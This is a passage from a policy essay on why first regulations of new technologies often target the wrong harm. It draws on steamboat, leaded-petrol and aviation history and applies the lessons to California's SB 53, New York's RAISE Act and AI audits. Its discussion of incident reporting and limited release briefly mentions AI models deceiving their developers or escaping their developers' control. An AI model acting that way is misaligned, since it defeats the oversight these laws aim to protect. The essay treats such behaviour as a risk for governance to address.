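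The hindsight objection is stronger for some drafters than for others. Nobody could have expected Parliament in 1865 to plan for millions of cars. But the experts of 1926 wrote down the danger and said what research was needed, so criticising what followed doesn't depend on hindsight. Nor does criticising the 1838 steamboat law, because Congress had paid for experiments on boilers and then passed a law that required no boiler test.

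The selection of cases is a more serious problem. Writers on AI policy choose the Red Flag Act and leaded petrol because they make good warnings, and nobody has a complete list of first rules to compare them with. Eight troubled rules would be alarming out of 20, but might be unremarkable out of 500. A fair test would take every new technology that one country regulated over a long period, record what the drafters of each rule feared, and only then look at what happened next.

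The choice of cases can also mislead in the opposite direction, because anyone who looks only at bad rules will overlook the harm of having none. Bartrip (1980), in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, cites a complaint that historians of government prefer successful reforms to failures. His own subject would not appear in a collection of first rules, because boilers on land killed many people in Victorian Britain but the government never set up regular inspections. France, by contrast, began setting technical standards for high-pressure steam engines in the 1820s (Fressoz, *Political economy of safety standards*).

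Bommasani and colleagues cite pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as American successes. They give an official estimate that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades. But the federal government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, when Americans had been driving for more than sixty years. Building codes also improved through long trial and error. These examples show that regulation can work well, but they are weak evidence of how often the first attempt does.

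The third difficulty is that a harm may have stayed small because the rule worked. This is hard to judge without good data, as the steamboat figures show. The western rivers had about 23 explosions per billion passenger-miles in the five years before 1838 and about 10 in the five years after. But the rate was already falling quickly before the first law, so the decline alone doesn't show that the law worked. Researchers could tell that the drop after 1852 was unusual only because they had nearly thirty years of earlier figures to compare it with.

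Few of the other cases have records like that. Factory rules probably did prevent deaths among the workers who made leaded petrol, which may be partly why the salient harm there looks small. But the feared epidemic from laboratory bacteria was very unlikely from the start. If frontier AI models cause no catastrophe in the next ten years, supporters of the new laws will credit the laws and critics will say the danger was imaginary, and the absence of a disaster will be consistent with both views.

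The cases therefore can show how first rules come to target the wrong harm, but not how often this happens. The same few mechanisms appear in very different fields, which is enough reason to look for them in a new law without assuming that the law has failed.

### Opposed lessons from the same history

Writers who use this history to advise on AI disagree about what to do. Dickinson would rely mostly on existing general law, such as negligence, fraud and contract law. His best example is the passenger lift. American courts handled early accidents by asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care, as they did with any other danger. Legislatures then added detailed rules. New York barred women from operating lifts before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson accepts that a new technology sometimes needs new law,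 but thinks legislators usually know too little to write it well and that large companies end up shaping it.

Several of the cases support him. The thieves who used a deepfake video call to steal $25 million broke existing law, and federal agents closed Backpage using older criminal statutes. Section 230 supports him even more strongly, because it replaced general law with a special rule. Without it, Kenneth Zeran could have argued that America Online should be liable for posts it knew about.

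A lawsuit needs a victim who can identify the harm, a cause that a court can trace, and a defendant who can pay. Families harmed by leaded petrol could not even have identified the harm. The 1838 steamboat law made lawsuits easier to win, but victims still brought few. Compensation would be even less useful after an epidemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

Bommasani and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, that early choices become difficult to change and the chance to influence them passes. Their main case is internet security. The early network was designed for a small group of users who trusted one another, although researchers were already calling for stronger protection in the 1970s. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program meant to count the computers online. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The government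 prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and these had become very expensive to fix by the time businesses and the public had moved online.

This argument is persuasive about technology but less so about law. NIH exempted most recombinant DNA research within five years of restricting it, and the Supreme Court struck down the main bans in the Communications Decency Act after 16 months. The rules that lasted, such as Section 230 and the generous limit on lead in petrol, were ones companies had built businesses on. Early action is therefore most valuable when delay would let an industry come to depend on the dangerous practice. But it can backfire if the first law is weak. Bommasani and colleagues note that mild federal tobacco rules overrode stronger state efforts.

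Keith Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks* focuses less on timing than on who runs the system. It argues that regulators need technical expertise and central oversight, and that rules should cover how people use a technology as well as how companies build it. One of its models is the NRC's resident inspectors, who have offices at nuclear plants but report to officials elsewhere. Lindsey also warns that industry can turn regulation to its advantage. Large meatpackers came to support federal inspection in 1906 because it restored public confidence in their products and taxpayers covered the cost.

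The steamboat laws support much of this. Specific tests and better inspectors came with a large fall in explosions, and the *Sultana* showed what could happen when officials did not enforce the rules. It is harder to say how much the central authority of 1871 added, because Langlois and colleagues' figures stop in 1860. Expertise and central control also do not guarantee that regulators will focus on the right risks. The Atomic Energy Commission had both, but its experts concentrated on pipes and paid too little attention to operators. The scientists at Asilomar were experts too, but few of them knew much about infectious disease.

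Much of the disagreement arises because the writers have different kinds of harm in mind. Dickinson's approach works best for familiar wrongs with identifiable victims, such as fraud. Bommasani and colleagues are more convincing about dangers that become harder to remove as a technology spreads, and Lindsey about known dangers that need regular inspection. When nobody has yet recognised a harm, all three approaches depend on someone noticing the early signs and having the power to act.

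## How rules can be written so that they can be corrected

A government can correct a misdirected rule only if it has evidence that the rule targets the wrong harm, and someone has both the power and a reason to change the rule. The 1926 rules on leaded petrol met none of these conditions, because the public research stopped and nobody had the job of revising them.

Some later American rules did better. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) started with 32 initiatives that supposedly kept rules up to date, most of them in health, safety and the environment. They looked for cases of what they call planned adaptation, in which officials had committed in advance to reconsider a rule and also gathered new evidence for that purpose.

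Only five of the 32 qualified. The researchers excluded more than half early on, either because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because these changed only minor requirements. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some of the others changed rules without studying their effects. The federal highway safety agency, by contrast, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that anyone had adjusted as a result.

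The five programmes dealt with air pollution, aviation safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. McCray and colleagues searched informally and did not compare these programmes with similar ones that never reviewed their earlier decisions. Their survey therefore shows that planned adaptation is possible, but not how much difference it makes.

### Evidence that the target is wrong

The air pollution programme is the most developed of the five. The EPA sets limits on the levels of six common pollutants in the air, and a 1977 law requires it to review each limit every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research, outside specialists check the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to change the limit.

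The programme helped to correct a poor proxy for the health risk of airborne particles. Early rules targeted visible black smoke, and the EPA measured the total amount of suspended particles. Studies then linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, so the EPA switched to measuring those under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. The choice of which particles to measure mattered a great deal, because estimates that McCray and colleagues cite imply that particle controls provide about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all American regulation.

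Congress also paid for ten years of research on questions the coming reviews would have to answer. Monitoring tends to decline without secure funding. Scientists used to update the recommended daily amounts of vitamins and minerals about every five years, with core funding from the National Institutes of Health. That funding ended in 1995, and each review now has to wait for a group of sponsors. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine government agencies as sponsors.

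Planned research can also answer only the questions somebody has thought to ask, whereas reports of accidents and near misses can expose dangers nobody was studying. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every American civil aviation accident, examines near misses and keeps a database that helps its staff find patterns.

Reporting works less well when people have reasons to keep quiet. A doctor who suspects that a drug has made a patient ill has to judge from very little evidence, doubt her own choice of treatment and find time to file a report. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance can be low even when reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines. They suggest incentives, such as the partial protection from punishment offered for reporting in aviation. Governments also need staff to read the reports. One estimate puts the cost of running the federal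 system for cyberattack reports at billions of dollars over ten years.

An independent audit depends less on a company's willingness to report its own problems, but the auditor has to be free to publish bad news. The US National Transportation Safety Board was part of the Department of Transportation until 1975. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft, critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations, and Congress made the board independent.

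Audits of AI companies are only beginning. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

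The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. A more lasting problem is that an auditor who checks whether a company follows its safety plan may never ask whether the plan covers the right dangers. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) warn in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that audits produce only an appearance of oversight when the government lacks the expertise to evaluate them. They compare audits to federal environmental impact statements, which can cost $250,000 to $2 million each although little is known about their benefits.

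Independent researchers could look for dangers that a company's plan omits. Bommasani and colleagues point out that there are thousands of these researchers, with more varied backgrounds than any company's staff. But AI companies' terms of service often prohibit this kind of testing, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and campaigners signed a letter asking for legal protection.

### Would incident reports reveal a harm nobody listed?

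The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Loss of control counts only if someone is injured or killed, and deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The other two kinds of incident are actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of, or tampering with, a model's parameters that leads to injury or death.

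Every item on the list of reportable incidents requires either physical injury or a link to the law's definition of catastrophe, so the reports are unlikely to reveal a harm the drafters did not consider. If AI tutors left a million children slightly worse at reading, their developers would not have to report it. The list also omits many near misses. After an attack like the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a developer would not have to file a report if nobody was hurt, the damage stayed below $1 billion and the model had not deceived its developer.

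New York's list is almost the same, but its deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. That period begins when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Faster reports help officials respond to an emergency, but they don't cover any additional kinds of harm.

Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but they must explain why the event fits the legal definition. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of internal risks, normally every three months, but these cover only catastrophic risk.

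Outsiders will have little chance to spot a pattern that officials miss. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests, and that the versions shared with legislators may leave out what companies call trade secrets. From January 2027, the state must produce an annual summary without names. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under the law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). With so few companies, the summary may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

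Bommasani and colleagues argue that a reporting system can reveal unexpected harms if it defines incidents by the damage done, such as injury or financial loss, without listing every cause. But they recommend starting with a narrow list of reportable incidents and widening it after regular reviews, because a broad list can bury serious reports under trivial ones. California adopted a narrow list but gave no agency the power to widen it, whereas New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements.

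Both laws would benefit from an open category for any serious harm that a developer did not expect. Slow harms would still be hard to notice, because they appear mainly in data about how people use AI over time. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 15 per cent for disclosing such information, the lowest average of any area.

### Power to change the rule

Each successive version of California's frontier AI legislation gave state agencies less power to update the rules. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required an agency to update the definition of covered models by regulation every year. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology can only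 advise the legislature.

The California Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and repeat the review every year. It accepted public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The law requires it to review only the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It could recommend a better threshold than 10²⁶ operations, but the required review does not cover the single-incident condition or the list of reportable incidents.

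The department must also favour definitions that developers can apply before training a model and that outsiders can verify. Both aims are sensible, but they make it harder to replace compute with a measure of capability.

Advice can work without formal power. The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the responsible authorities have carried out over 80 per cent of the more than 10,000 it has issued, according to a congressional report that McCray and colleagues cite. Many of these recommendations go to agencies that can act on them directly, whereas California's legislature would have to pass a new law to act on a recommendation.

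The NTSB example also shows the value of separating the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. All five programmes in the survey do this, so officials do not have to judge their own past decisions. New York puts more of the work in one office, which receives the incident reports, can issue regulations and, according to Fisher Phillips, charges developers fees to fund oversight. From January 2028 it must also report to the governor and legislature, with any recommendations for changing the Act. It is therefore better equipped to correct mistakes than California's department, but nobody outside the office has a formal duty to check its judgement.

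Agencies can revise rules more easily when they have a clear procedure. NIH once took thirty months over one revision, but with a clear procedure it made changes about every three months. Since 1946 Americans have been able to ask a federal agency to amend a rule, and the agency must explain any refusal. In 2002 the White House budget office reported that the public had nominated 71 rules for reconsideration, and agencies had to defend 23 of them in writing. By 2004 the office had apparently abandoned the exercise.

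Regulators can also write rules that need fewer changes. An outcome-based standard sets the result that companies or governments must achieve and leaves the method open. The EPA's air limits work this way. If the 1926 rules had limited lead in city air instead of lead per gallon, they would have become stricter as traffic grew. But regulators can still choose the wrong outcome, as the EPA did when it counted particles of every size. For AI, they also need an outcome they can measure, which is easier for fraudulent payments than for the risk of an epidemic.

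### A reason to act

Officials often prefer to leave an old rule alone. McCray and colleagues found that no agency had enthusiastically promoted self-correction, and that where it existed, outsiders, often Congress, had imposed it. Officials had some good reasons to be reluctant. Reviewing old rules takes money from writing new ones, a change of mind can look like weakness, and companies may resist a rule they expect to change soon.

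Under a sunset clause, a law expires unless its supporters win another vote to keep it. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that this suits newly recognised risks. By the time of renewal, legislators know more and public alarm may have faded. Lobbyists also have a stronger reason to be honest, because they'll face the same legislators again.

The evidence on sunset clauses is less encouraging than the theory. From 1976 about half the American states passed general sunset laws, under which agencies or regulations had to be justified at regular intervals. Gersen reports that these laws quickly fell out of favour because the reviews were expensive and seemed to achieve little. One legal scholar he cites concluded that the laws had removed only trivial regulations. Gersen also admits that legislators may think less carefully about a law because it is temporary. Kysar (2011) denies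 that sunset clauses tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility.

A temporary law can be revised when it is renewed, or it can lapse. Many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, were temporary. Congress renewed most of them in 2006 and added privacy protections, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking*. A 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapsed after ten years, although some legislators had proposed making it permanent.

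A mandatory review is less drastic because the rule stays in force while officials reconsider it. The EPA has often missed its five-year deadlines, and it started several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. The deadline still mattered because outsiders could enforce it. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review their old rules, but McCray and colleagues found published results only for Bush's 90-day exercise in 1992. A senior adviser on regulatory reform later had trouble identifying any specific changes that resulted.

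Legislators can also write changes into a law in advance. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes triggers that would impose new duties once AI models reached a particular capability or caused a particular amount of harm. Several AI companies have voluntarily made similar "if-then" promises. Dickinson and Frazier suggest sunrise clauses, which delay a law until regulators are ready to enforce it. Such a clause could have spared the EU from amending the AI Act at the last minute to postpone its high-risk rules.

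Skladany's proposal is largely untested for AI. A trigger also responds only to what its drafters chose to measure, so it can strengthen a rule against a known harm, but someone still has to discover unknown harms.

### Waiting, a fixed rule and a revisable rule

An example with invented numbers shows when revising a rule is worthwhile. Suppose a country is about to allow AI agents that pay people's household bills. Legislators think there is a 60 per cent chance that the main harm will be criminals tricking the agents into sending them money, and a 40 per cent chance that it will be something nobody has thought of.

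The harm that matters, whichever it turns out to be, costs the public $10 million a year without a suitable rule and $2 million with one. Any rule costs companies $1 million a year to follow. After three years, everyone can see which harm matters. Legislators are planning for ten years and have three choices.

- They can wait three years and then write the right rule. This costs $10 million a year for three years and $3 million a year for seven, a total of $51 million.
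- They can pass a fixed rule against theft. If they have guessed correctly, it costs $3 million a year, or $30 million in total. If not, it costs $11 million a year, or $110 million.
- They can pass the same rule but spend another $500,000 a year on monitoring and reviews. A correct guess now costs $35 million. A wrong one costs $11 million a year for three years and $3 million a year for seven, plus $5 million for the monitoring, or $59 million.

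| Choice | Cost if theft is the main harm | Cost if it is something else | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $51 million | $51 million | $51 million |
| Fixed rule | $30 million | $110 million | $62 million |
| Revisable rule | $35 million | $59 million | $44.6 million |

The revisable rule is the cheapest on average. The fixed rule is best only if legislators are more than about 91 per cent sure that theft is the main harm, because the monitoring would then rarely pay for itself. Waiting is best if they are less than one-third sure, or if the rule is expensive to follow. If compliance cost companies $4 million a year, waiting would cost $72 million on average and the revisable rule $74.6 million.

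These results assume that legislators always act on the evidence. If there were only a 50 per cent chance that they would, the revisable rule would average $55.8 million and the fixed rule would still average $62 million. The average for waiting would rise to $75.5 million, because the public might have no protection for the whole ten years.

The example overstates the case for waiting because it assumes that the evidence appears even when nobody pays to look for it. It also overstates the case for the revisable rule by assuming that companies can adapt to a change at no cost.

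### Objections to revisable rules

Uncertainty is costly for companies, and McCray and colleagues suggest that a company may prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that keeps changing. Skladany replies that a law can reduce uncertainty by stating in advance what will change and under what conditions. This is a good argument for triggers and scheduled reviews, but a weaker one for giving an agency broad power to rewrite a rule whenever it likes. Laws that nobody planned to change can also change unpredictably, especially after a disaster.

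Reviews also give companies another chance to shape a rule. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* explains the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to win such contests because a few companies with much at stake lobby harder than a large public whose members each have little at stake. Campaign groups may struggle to fund lobbying every five years. The EPA's process offers some protection because outside scientists check the evidence before policy officials decide what to do. This check would be harder to copy for frontier AI, where the companies hold much of the relevant evidence.

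Revision can strengthen rules as well as weaken them, though some critics fear it will only weaken them. New York's RAISE Act is a recent example of weakening. The original Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amended version cut these to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect. Other revisions have had mixed results. The EPA's reviews have tightened some air limits and relaxed others, and the EU's 2026 amendment added a ban while delaying other rules.

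Under a sunset clause, opponents can end a rule by blocking the vote to renew it. When the original danger is serious, a mandatory review that leaves the old rule in force until officials replace it is safer. The law should also require reviewers to look for harms that the rule omits, because reviewers who consider only the rule's costs are more likely to recommend weakening it.

In the United States, Congress could override state AI laws before anyone has learned from comparing California's 15-day reporting rule, New York's 72-hour rule and Illinois's audits. IAPP reports that the White House issued an order intended to limit such laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

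States are imperfect laboratories, however, because one large state's rule can spread across the country, as Dickinson and Frazier point out. California's fire-safety standard for furniture effectively became a national one, and manufacturers everywhere used flame-retardant chemicals whose health harms became clear only later. If AI companies follow the strictest state law everywhere, there will be few differences between states to compare.

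SB 53 suggests a compromise by letting developers follow a federal reporting rule that California's emergency office has found substantially equivalent to the state's own, or stricter. The office must withdraw its approval if the federal rule stops meeting that standard. A federal law could similarly set a minimum and let states require more. A single national rule with no revision procedure would be riskier, because a wrong first guess would apply to the whole country.

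Revision helps least when the damage from the first mistake cannot be undone. Suppose that, if the unknown harm in the example proved to be the main one, it would have a 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible $1 billion disaster in the first three years. That would add $40 million to the revisable rule's average cost, nearly doubling it.

One response is to limit the damage an early mistake can do. Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, describes adaptive licensing for medicines. Regulators approve a drug earlier than usual, but only for patients whose likely benefit justifies the risk. They then follow those patients through registries and health records, and adjust the licence as they learn more. An AI company could similarly release a powerful model first to a small group of users whom it monitors closely.

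A limited release works only if the danger appears on a small scale and people can contain it. It would not help if a model escaped its developer's control before release, or if one early user obtained instructions for making a dangerous virus. For dangers like these, it is safer to start with strict rules and relax them as evidence accumulates, as the Asilomar scientists recommended, even if this delays some useful research.
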